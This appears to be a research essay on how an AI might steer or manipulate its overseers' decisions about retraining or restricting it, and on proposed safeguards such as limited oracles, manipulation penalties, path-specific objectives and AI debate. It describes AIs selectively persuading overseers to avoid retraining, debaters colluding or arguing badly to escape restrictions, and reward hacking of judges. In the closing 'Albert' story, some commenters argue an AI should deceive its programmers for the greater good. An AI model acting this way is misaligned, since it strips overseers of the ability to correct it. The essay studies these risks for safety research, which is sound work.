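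A forecast of her own decision can also influence that decision. If the system announces a 90% chance that she will retrain the AI, she may take this as a sign that she should, while a forecast of 10% may lead her to drop the idea. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The release code would have to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. This at least makes the choice visible, whereas an ordinary adviser could make it without telling anyone.

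Scientist AI is still in development. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-rewriting software must achieve but does not give a finished method. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported in September that LawZero had received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it might arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing fast.

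### Who sets the terms

All these designs limit the AI's choices by leaving some of them to people, who may have their own reasons for wanting a particular answer. If a developer gives a low-bandwidth oracle the options "retrain next month", "retrain next year" and "never", nobody will learn that the best answer would have been "now". A counterfactual oracle will honestly give a lower figure for fatal accidents than for all accidents, so someone who wants a reassuring number can ask only about fatal accidents. A manager could also show the overseer only the most favourable forecasts, as the valet could with the photographs.

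Quantilization gives power to whoever picks the experts. Suppose they all work for the developer, and one in five of their reports plays down a fault. If the AI scores reports by how likely they are to win approval, and *q* is 20% or less, every report it sends may play down the fault. For Scientist AI, someone has to choose the data, the initial assumptions and the level of risk at which the system withholds an answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the data or the assumptions to steer people towards harmful outcomes, but they leave this problem out of their analysis.

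These human choices are easier to inspect than an AI's reasons for picking a message. An outside reviewer can read a list of permitted answers, suggest a missing option or ask who selected the experts. The review is more useful if the developer has to make these choices before anyone knows which answer would suit the developer. The reviewer also needs to know enough to notice what is missing, which may be hard with an unfamiliar kind of AI.

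## Penalising or ignoring an AI's effect on its overseer's mind

An oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers can't explain much. Some researchers would instead let an AI say anything, but remove what it gains by influencing people. They could lower its score when it changes what people value, or calculate the score as if the AI had no influence on anyone.

### A penalty for changing people's values

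In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024), a researcher at MIRI, argues that an AI's only goal should be corrigibility, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). Earlier plans combined corrigibility with a useful goal, such as curing cancer. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, explains that the useful goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Under Harms's plan, an AI would work on cancer only because its overseers had asked it to. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Harms nevertheless calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would rather slow AI development.

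He considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility. In the most mathematical essay of the series, he tries to capture it in a formula:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Here π is the AI's policy, its rule for what to do in every situation, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. V is the person's values, and P(V | π) gives the probability of each possible set of values if the AI follows π. sim measures how similar two distributions are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The AI's score is the extra power it gives the person compared with doing nothing, multiplied by how closely her values match what they would have been if it had done nothing.

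Harms defines a person's power as how much better things turn out, by her own standards, when her actions express her values than when they express random ones. In his example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 70 to her on average. If her orders expressed random tastes instead, her meals would be worth about 13, so her power is about 57. If the servants ignored her orders and brought pizza because they could tell from her face that she wanted it, she would eat better but have no power. By the same measure, an overseer has no power over a decision if an AI can get her approval whatever she values.

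Empowerment alone wouldn't rule out brainwashing, because replacing a person's values might make her easier to empower. The similarity term penalises this. One measure Harms suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the AI makes a person certain to hold a value that she would otherwise have held with probability *p*, the similarity is *p*. Suppose an overseer would have had a 60% chance of ending up caring more about speed than safety. An AI that made this outcome certain would keep 60% of its score. An AI that gave her a bizarre value, with a one in a million chance of arising otherwise, would lose almost all of its score. So the penalty is small when she could easily have ended up with either value.

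Harms said from the start that the formula was wrong. It penalises every change in values, including changes that people would welcome on reflection, such as those that come from discussing the history of philosophy. It might even lead the AI to make people unlearn what it had taught them. A commenter added that the AI couldn't protect people from anyone else's manipulation, since that manipulation would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed, and wrote that in the extreme the AI might carry out the manipulation itself on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done it.

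He suggested a shorter comparison, with what the person would value if the AI froze only for the present moment. That baseline would be roughly what she values now, so the AI could help her keep out other people's influence. But the penalty for changing her values gradually would be small. On the measure above, raising the chance that the overseer puts speed first from 60% to 90% in one step would lower the AI's score by 20%. If the AI took six steps of five points, with a new baseline each time, no step would lower its score by more than about 1%.

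In November 2025 Harms reported a worse flaw, in the empowerment part of the formula. The formula defines power as one average minus another, so an AI can increase it by lowering the second average, which covers cases in which a person's orders match her values. An AI that knew both her orders and her values could obey her whenever they differed and ruin the world whenever they matched, which in practice is nearly always. Multiplying a dangerous goal by a penalty doesn't make it safe, even though the flaw isn't in the penalty itself.

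Harms had already advised against training an AI on the formula, and preferred training it to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. Someone would still have to decide which examples count as manipulation. He proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a few familiar tasks, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else.

Another commenter suggested that each instruction should allow the AI an ordinary amount of influence over the overseer. If she asks for a philosophy lesson, the AI would teach it in a typical way, without protecting her current opinions or choosing subtle framings to shift them. This resembles quantilization, since both rely on what is usual. Harms thought it might work but worried about the details. For example, an AI might use up its allowed influence by letting a propagandist brainwash her in return for resources.

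### Scoring the AI as if it had no influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove an AI's reason for changing people's minds, rather than to keep their minds unchanged. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and if deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples, and an overseer's opinion of an AI seems to fit the definition too.

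Suppose an AI writes a report on itself, and two chains of cause and effect connect the report to its reward:

- report → overseer's opinion → AI stays in service → reward
- report → completeness, as graded by an independent checker → reward

The AI has a reason to influence the overseer's opinion only if an unbroken chain runs from the report through her opinion to the reward. The developers therefore cut the arrow from the report to her opinion, but only in the calculation of the reward. In reality she still reads the report and reacts to it. If *a* is the report and *Z* is her opinion, the AI's score is

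U(*a*, *Z*ᵈ),

where *Z*ᵈ is the opinion she would have formed after some default report.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in service is worth 10 points, completeness is worth up to one point, and the default report gives the AI a 40% chance of staying in service. The AI can choose between two reports, both entirely true.

| | Completeness | Chance of staying in service | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
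|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.9 | 40% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| One-sided report | 0.7 | 80% | 8.7 | 4.7 |

An AI with the ordinary objective sends the one-sided report. Under the path-specific objective, both reports earn the same 4 points for staying in service, so the AI chooses the more complete one. Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer also removes the motive to slant it, but the path-specific objective doesn't require anyone to hide answers.

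Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. An AI with this objective might likewise have no reason to correct an overseer who already trusted it too much.

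They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the motive is therefore enough only if people's minds are "stable", meaning that influence nobody intended is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but they also imagine a user who finds radicalising articles the most interesting. An overseer's judgement may not be stable either, because habits that nobody assigned to a model, like those of the agent in Anthropic's trial, could influence her.

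Developers also have to choose the default report and estimate what the overseer would have thought of it. This estimate must not depend on the report the AI actually sends, or the AI will again have a motive to influence the overseer. Experiments alone can't measure effects that unfold over several steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions for those.

### Facts that change what people want

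Byrnes's objections in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* apply to both designs. He objects to Harms's penalty because even plain facts can change what a person wants. If so, an AI that has to leave people's wants alone can't inform them. He also rejects limits on an AI's overall impact, because good advice can change someone's goals as much as manipulation can.

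Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, even though he then gives up his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. In another example, he learned on his drive home that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, but he still wanted to get home just as much. Byrnes then added a note to his essay that his objection might be overstated, though he still didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the brain-like AI he studies.

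The reply spares ordinary information from the penalty, but it also spares most steering. An overseer's wish to run only safe systems is a terminal value, while her decision to approve a particular system is a plan. An AI can select facts to change that plan without changing the value behind it. The valet's photographs change the billionaire's opinion of his grandnephews but not his wish to reward kindness, so the similarity term wouldn't penalise the valet for showing them. It would penalise him for teaching the billionaire what makes a charity good, even if he taught it fairly, because that might change the billionaire's values. The empowerment term could discourage steering that works whatever the overseer values, but that term is the part of the formula that failed.

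Byrnes considers another baseline that might be fairer to good teaching, which is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But he doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

A commenter on his essay describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, that uses many baselines at once. The AI considers what the person's future self would think under each action it might take. It takes an action only if those future selves approve of it on the whole. A super-persuasive advertisement for paperclips would win over anyone who saw it, but most of the future selves never see it, and they would hate a world full of paperclips. The result depends on how much weight each future self gets. The commenter also expects terrible results with extremely intelligent AI if the method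 relies only on future humans.

Byrnes's objection to indifference applies to path-specific objectives, although he states it more generally. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover unfamiliar truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doubts that a brain-like AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. Explaining well, as his "disagreeable nerd" does, means optimising the listener's beliefs, which affect what the listener wants.

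Suppose we remove the independent checker from the example of the two reports, so that all of the AI's reward depends on the overseer's opinion. If the reward then ignores the report's effect on that opinion, a clear report and an unreadable one earn the same score.

This is a strong objection to an AI that is indifferent to everything its listener thinks. It is weaker against the AI that a commenter on his essay proposed, which cares whether she understands but not what she concludes. That AI wouldn't try to get around a bias that made her dismiss an argument she fully understood. Another commenter suggested that an AI helping its developers write the rules for its own conduct could leave a note explaining why it feared a rule would work badly, but shouldn't frame the whole discussion to get a different rule.

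### Aiming for understanding

People had debated this compromise years earlier. Armstrong (2019) claimed in *How much can value learning be disentangled?* that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that developers can still rule out extreme manipulation. In the discussion that followed, he argued that the two differ only in whether people end up understanding the situation better. He considered a reward for improving people's understanding to be a reward for manipulation, because the AI would be aiming to produce particular mental states.

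A commenter objected that every teacher would then be a manipulator, and that teachers seem able to measure understanding well enough. The commenter also thought it would be easier to define good explanation and forbid everything else than to define every improper kind of influence. Computer security experts do something similar when they block everything not on an approved list.

The same commenter suggested choosing facts by their *value of information*, which is how much a fact can be expected to improve the listener's decisions, given her own beliefs and preferences. Suppose an overseer gains 10 by approving a sound system, loses 20 by approving a faulty one and gets nothing by refusing. She is 60% sure that the system is sound, so she would refuse. A test that is right 90% of the time would be worth 4.6 to her on average, because she would approve the system if it passed. A test that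 is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing to her, because she would refuse whatever the result.

An AI following this rule would report the more accurate test, whether the system had passed or failed it. The rule prevents steering because the AI picks the question before it considers the answer. If it could see the results first, it could again choose the ones that suited it.

The rule's drawback is that it relies on the listener's beliefs even where the AI knows better. If the overseer thinks a test is nearly useless and only the AI knows that it exposed a dangerous fault, the AI won't report the result. Another participant in the debate raised the opposite problem, in which the listener would welcome a fact that the speaker knows will do harm, like the four accurate results that led the learner to a worse option.

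Armstrong proposed testing the listener instead. *True understanding comes from passing exams* points out that a true statement may be incomprehensible or thoroughly misleading. An AI might truthfully say that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that the strategy works by killing everyone. A listener who understood the strategy could answer further questions about it.

Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to retrain an AI, and the AI writes her a report. Someone else who has seen the evidence sets her ten questions, which the AI doesn't see. Five concern facts that favour retraining, such as how often the AI concealed an error, and five concern facts that favour leaving it alone, such as how much useful ability earlier systems lost in retraining. After a one-sided report, she might answer five questions correctly on one side and one on the other. After a balanced report of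 the same length, she might answer three correctly on each side. If the AI's reward is her score on the weaker side, whatever she decides about retraining, the balanced report earns three points and the one-sided report earns one, even though her total is six either way.

An AI has more reason to steer its overseer if the exam is only a condition that its reports must meet than if the exam is its whole objective. Suppose a hundred reports would all earn full marks. An AI that cares only about the marks has no reason to prefer any of them, but one that also wants to avoid retraining can send the most persuasive. As in the earlier example of a thousand messages, a choice of a hundred would still give it many ways to influence the overseer.

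Sometimes an overseer's understanding can't be separated from her verdict. If tests show that an AI will disable its monitoring unless its developers retrain it, an overseer who understands this has almost reached her verdict. Rewarding the AI for her understanding then also rewards it for her verdict. If the tests are right, this is no more harmful than teaching her a valid proof. But if the AI is mistaken and whoever examines her understanding shares the mistake, the AI is rewarded for passing it on to her.

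Values are harder to test. An exam can check whether the overseer knows how often a serious error occurs, but not whether she gives it the right weight. If the examiner counts "very serious" as the correct answer, the AI has a reason to alarm her. If the examiner leaves the question out, the AI can influence her view without affecting its marks. A participant in the 2019 discussion thought that false understanding would be fairly easy to test for, perhaps by simulating how well the person could predict things. It would be harder to detect an AI that drew attention to some parts of a person's mind and not others. A report could remind the overseer of her fear of accidents or of her hope for new medicines, and she might get the same marks either way.

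Armstrong also argued that understanding itself changes people's values. He wrote that in practice it tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He mostly welcomed this but could see why others might object. He thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define a form of it free of manipulation.

### A scheme that guarantees true sentences

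Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an AI five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Waiting for human approval before it acts
2. Keeping its off switch usable
3. Telling the truth
4. Avoiding irreversible effects
5. Being useful at its task

The weights are far enough apart that usefulness can't compensate for a safety violation. Nayebi proves that an AI maximising the weighted total always waits for approval and never lies. If developers can only approximate the scores, the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

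The truthfulness score is +1 if every sentence the AI utters is true of the world and of what the AI has observed, and −1 otherwise. It is a content rule and doesn't restrict which true statements the AI selects or omits, so a true but one-sided report scores +1, and so does silence. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measuring this score by checking factual accuracy.

The usefulness score can influence that choice. Suppose two true messages do equally well on the four safety scores, but one has a 50% chance of winning approval and the other has an 80% chance. If the AI gets one point for carrying out the task and none for a shutdown, it sends the more persuasive message. This pushes the overseer towards the better decision when the usefulness score matches what is good for people, but one reason for asking her is that the score may be wrong.

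Nayebi also proves that the AI does people no harm on average, but the proof, like Carey and Everitt's, assumes a vigilant overseer. To judge correctly when to shut the AI down, she must account for how it chooses its messages, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge does with the prosecutor's evidence. An overseer who takes each true message at face value may not be vigilant, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

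The score for avoiding irreversible effects doesn't clearly solve the problem. It compares the AI's expectations for several chosen quantities before and after it acts. Developers could include the overseer's opinions among those quantities, but the AI would then lose points for informing her, as it would under Harms's penalty. They might do better to add her exam result as a separate score and rank it above usefulness. The AI could then use its predictions of her verdict only to choose among messages that led to the same exam result. A ten-question exam would leave many ties, though a more detailed one would leave fewer.

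## Two AI systems arguing opposite sides before a human judge

An overseer who reads one AI's report may not know what it left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI point out the omissions. Two copies of a system answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the copy that gave her the most true and useful information. Each copy is rewarded for winning and only one can win, so each has a reason to mention whatever the other omits. Both can still choose their words for their effect on the judge.

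The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

In one example, Alice and Bob advise the judge on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. That is true of the ordinary service, but Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

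The same could happen in a debate about approving an AI system. Suppose Alice, like the adviser in an earlier example, mentions only the 40 safety tests that the system passed. Bob, unlike a fact-checker, gains by finding what she left out, so he points out that the system failed two other tests, which checked whether it would disable its own monitoring. Alice now has to explain those failures, and listing more passes wouldn't help her.

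A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and splits that total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. Deciding whether to retrain an AI is harder to divide this way, because the judge may have to weigh many pieces of evidence that can't simply be added together.

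Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI. Once trained, the system can answer without a debate, but the overseer then has to trust that training made it honest. For an important decision, she could still ask for a debate.

### When competing persuaders reveal more

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor won 60 convictions although only 30 of the 100 defendants were guilty. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order any investigation. The defence can then order a test that clears the 30 innocent people the prosecutor's evidence incriminates, and the prosecutor can order the same test if the defence tries to blur the evidence against the guilty. Either lawyer can reveal the whole truth, so neither can do better than the 30 correct convictions. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states this as a general result for persuaders with exactly opposed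 interests. In this example, the lawyers stop only when everything is known, so the judge is right in all 100 cases instead of 70.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) examined when competing persuaders reveal more than colluding ones. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), their condition is that each persuader can bring about, on its own, any outcome in which the listener knows more. In practice, each needs access to all the facts. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reports that Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is necessary and sufficient in a broad class of settings.

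If only the prosecutor could order forensic tests, the defence might be unable to clear anyone. An AI debater without access to a system's test records would be in the same position. The persuaders also need different aims. If the second lawyer wanted convictions too, the judge would still convict 60 people. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) similarly finds, in a model where persuaders release information over time, that they reveal more when there are more of them or their preferences are less aligned.

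### Judges who could not see the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in early experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with three rounds of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science fiction story, which they had read but the judge couldn't see. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

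| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive, for instance by having them write several drafts and use the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser used such methods, but more accurate when both debaters did. The drafts helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, probably because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

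Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotation checks, a debater could have invented a different story. Their debaters' only advantage over the judges was information, but future systems may also reason better than their judges.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges and a stronger model. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among people given a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change that could be due to chance. The people who read debates started lower, so they had more room to improve, and more than four in ten of them still chose the false statement afterward.

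Irving and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote might make up for the biases of individual judges. In the new experiment, votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 65% of the time after a debate. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

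In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, but in most debates one of them also used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges identified which side had used a trick. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have a smaller effect. But they did not tailor the tricks to individual judges, as a system that could predict each judge's reactions might.

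Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may reflect differences in the stories' difficulty rather than speaking order, because there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

Other researchers have used AI judges on problems with checkable answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings of models, reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is the kind of error an overseer most wants to avoid when approving a system. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge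 at spotting errors, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

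The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this by limiting its objections to 150 words, although this sometimes kept it from explaining a point clearly. So this training needed a content rule even with an opponent present.

### When both debaters far outmatch the judge

Suppose both debaters are far better than any person at predicting what will convince the judge. We can use the rating system from chess, which Khan and colleagues applied to debaters, to separate the effects of skill and truth. A debater whose rating is *D* points higher than its opponent's wins with probability

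1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Suppose, with invented figures, that arguing the true side gives a debater a 100-point rating advantage. Between equally skilled debaters, the truthful one wins 64% of the time. If its opponent is 200 points more skilled, it wins 36% of the time. Raising both debaters' skill equally doesn't change these win rates unless it also changes the advantage of arguing the true side. If that advantage rose to 300 points, the truthful debater would win 85% of debates between equals.

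Debate therefore needs debaters of similar skill and a judge who can tell when an objection succeeds. Irving and colleagues use two copies of the same model to keep the debaters equal. In the experiment with the stories, the advantage of having the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging, but those judges could rely on genuine quotations. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and others found that debate did best of four oversight methods for a given gap in ability, but that all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

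A skilled debater might also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in time. In that case, the opponent's failure to refute the argument no longer shows that it is sound. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) partly addresses this problem with protocols in which the honest debater can win using a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. This guarantee applies to questions that the debaters can break down into precise steps for a judge to check. Many questions about whether to approve an AI can't be broken down this way.

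Irving and colleagues also considered whether a debater could manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to achieve this, and that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt. To remove any advantage from speaking order, they suggested having both debaters speak at once, or holding the debate twice with the order reversed.

Debaters can still steer a judge who reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can often win with any of several honest arguments, and can choose the one that best serves some other purpose. For example, an AI debater might correctly persuade an overseer that another system is unsafe, but choose arguments that also make her reluctant to retrain the debater.

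In one debate protocol, a debater has to estimate many probabilities, and the judge can detect only sizeable errors. By shading each estimate slightly in the same direction, the debater can reveal information that has nothing to do with the question and still win. One proposed remedy is for the opponent to look for errors that persist over several rounds. This catches repeated shading, but it wouldn't necessarily catch a debater that chose among true arguments for their side effects.

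### Questions of value

Debate works best when a further fact can show that one side is wrong. Suppose Alice says that retraining an AI would make it lose useful skills, and Bob says that the AI sometimes conceals its errors. Both may be right, and the overseer still has to decide which point matters more. She at least hears both, whereas the analysts in Anthropic's trial worked with an agent that argued for only one option.

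In the earlier example of a thousand true messages, an AI that predicted the overseer well could raise or lower the chance of approval by 29 percentage points. If two equally good AIs push in opposite directions and their effects add up, those effects cancel out. But if one AI predicts the overseer well and the other poorly, a system with a 50% chance of approval will end up with a chance of about 73% or 27%, depending on which side the better predictor takes.

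Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, compared with 78% when it heard from a single adviser. Debate therefore seems to have made the judge somewhat harder to influence, but no more likely to reconsider a mistaken value. Skill still mattered, since OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when the researchers balanced which side each model argued. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour the second speaker.

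The models could also choose which side to argue. If the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's own view, the model often switched to the side it expected the judge to prefer. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. On a question of value, both might then tell the judge what she wants to hear. Assigning them opposite sides would prevent this, but on a factual question it would force one to defend a falsehood.

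Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate might work for identifying animals in pictures but not for complex moral questions. They suggested testing it on questions where people's first answers tend to be biased, to see whether longer debates reduce the bias. They also wanted judges to reward a debater for showing that a question can't be settled. That could help an overseer facing a close decision, who might prefer to wait or to restrict the AI more tightly in the meantime.

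### When both debaters want the same verdict

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, might both prefer to avoid new restrictions on systems like themselves. Suppose Alice has to argue for such a restriction, which will take effect if Alice wins. A better argument makes winning and being restricted more likely by the same amount, so if Alice cares more about avoiding the restriction than about winning, Alice does best to argue badly. Bob, a copy of Alice arguing the other side, has no reason to object. The two don't need to agree on this in advance, and the judge may see a lively debate in which the case for restriction seems weak.

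Irving and colleagues propose keeping the reward strictly competitive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but feared that the two would collude by telling consistent lies. If each cares only about winning, a debater that holds back a good argument loses to one that doesn't. That works as long as training hasn't given the systems another goal that outweighs the reward. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate improved accuracy even when prompts encouraged the model to misbehave, which is somewhat reassuring. But an instruction in a prompt may be easier to override than a goal acquired in training, and two debaters working on a mathematics problem have no common interest to protect.

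Using a model from another developer would make the debaters less alike, but both might still prefer fewer restrictions on AI. The overseer could instead have people argue for the restriction, with full access to the evidence and help from simpler AI tools. They would write more slowly and know fewer facts than the AI arguing against them. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses would help them, since a similar limit removed AI's measurable lead over coached human debaters.

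## What part an AI may take in a decision about its own limits: the case of Albert

An AI that argues about restrictions on systems like itself has an interest in the result, whoever argues against it. Overseers might therefore want to decide in advance how far an AI may take part in such a decision. A forum user called Douglas_Reay posted a story in 2014 that shows why this is hard even when the AI means well. The story opens the thread *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*

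### Two sets of slides

Albert is a young AI whose programmers let it improve its abilities slowly, so that they can check each change. It wants to do what is good for people. It also wants to be open about its thinking, because it knows it may make mistakes and trusts the programmers to catch them.

While the programmers are out getting coffee, Albert learns about Bertram, an AI that a Japanese financial company built to help with its investments. Bertram is younger, but the company lets it improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it and threaten its goals. Albert decides to advise the programmers to let it improve faster, and believes they ought to prefer the result.

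Albert prepares slides that present the facts as accurately and fairly as possible. With a few minutes to spare, it predicts that the programmers would respond to them by following procedure and hoping for the best, because they have signed a contract that forbids them to speed up Albert's improvement without an oversight committee's approval. Albert then designs a more frightening set of slides that echo horror films the programmers have seen and exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. It predicts that this version would get the limits lifted at once. The programmers are about to walk in, and the question in the story is which version Albert should show them.

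The frightening slides would break any sensible content rule. The neutral slides would pass, but Albert now expects that showing them will lead the programmers to refer the matter to the committee. It can also predict the effect of holding them back. The commenter mentioned earlier thought this made manipulation unavoidable.

Whether Albert is steering the programmers, though, depends on why it shows them the neutral slides. It isn't steering if it would have shown those slides regardless of the reaction it predicted. But if its policy is to show the neutral slides when they will lead to the decision it wants and the frightening ones when they won't, it is steering even when the neutral slides are enough and the programmers see only a fair account. The programmers couldn't tell from the slides which policy Albert was following.

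Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, describes in *User maximization* (2016) how an AI can end up with the worse policy. He points out that if the quantity an AI maximises depends partly on what its user does, the AI has in effect been told to optimise the user. For example, an AI that maximises the chance of carrying out its instructions has a reason to get people to give it easier ones. Similarly, Albert began with the aim of informing the programmers, but once it was aiming for their agreement, it could use their fears to get it.

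### What the commenters would have Albert do

Some commenters favoured the frightening slides. One compared Albert to a school-leaver with an excellent job offer whose father insists on university. The boy could win his father over by pretending the job would leave time for lectures, and the commenter thought both the boy and Albert should deceive "for the greater good". Another compared Albert's choice to lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. But the programmers are there to check Albert's judgement, and the murderer has no such role.

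Another proposal was an automatic report that Albert couldn't prevent, a text message warning the programmers that Albert was thinking of manipulating them to avert a disaster. They would then learn that Albert had considered other messages and why, which they couldn't learn by inspecting the slides. One participant doubted that a system could easily pick out the calculations worth reporting, since many of Albert's decisions might have large effects. The warning could also be very persuasive. Programmers who read that their AI thinks a disaster is close enough to justify deceiving them might panic without seeing any slides, and an AI that knew about the system could trigger it on purpose. The commenter who proposed the report still wanted Albert to know about it, because Albert would otherwise misjudge how open it was being.

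A third suggestion was to suspend Albert as soon as it began planning around the programmers' reactions. That would stop the frightening slides, but it might also stop Albert from telling anyone about Bertram, in which case the programmers would have to find that information in its records.

Another proposal is to forbid Albert to simulate ways of manipulating its programmers. Critics replied that Albert then couldn't find out whether honesty would lead to catastrophe. Defenders answered that Albert wouldn't need to know if it had already committed never to manipulate its programmers. They argued that manipulation would help in few situations, while being willing to use it makes an AI less trustworthy in every situation. When asked whether the commitment should lapse once Albert was much wiser than any human, one defender replied that this is when an AI is most dangerous. However, the ban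 wouldn't cover the prediction that started Albert's trouble, because Albert was predicting the reaction to its *neutral* slides, which involved no manipulation.

The best answer in the thread is that Albert should defer to its programmers even when it disagrees with them, because their oversight would never change anything if Albert obeyed only when it agreed. Albert had accepted that oversight because its own judgment might be wrong, and it might be wrong about Bertram. One participant imagined that the company was about to switch Bertram off, and that someone had leaked incomplete information to see whether Albert would panic.

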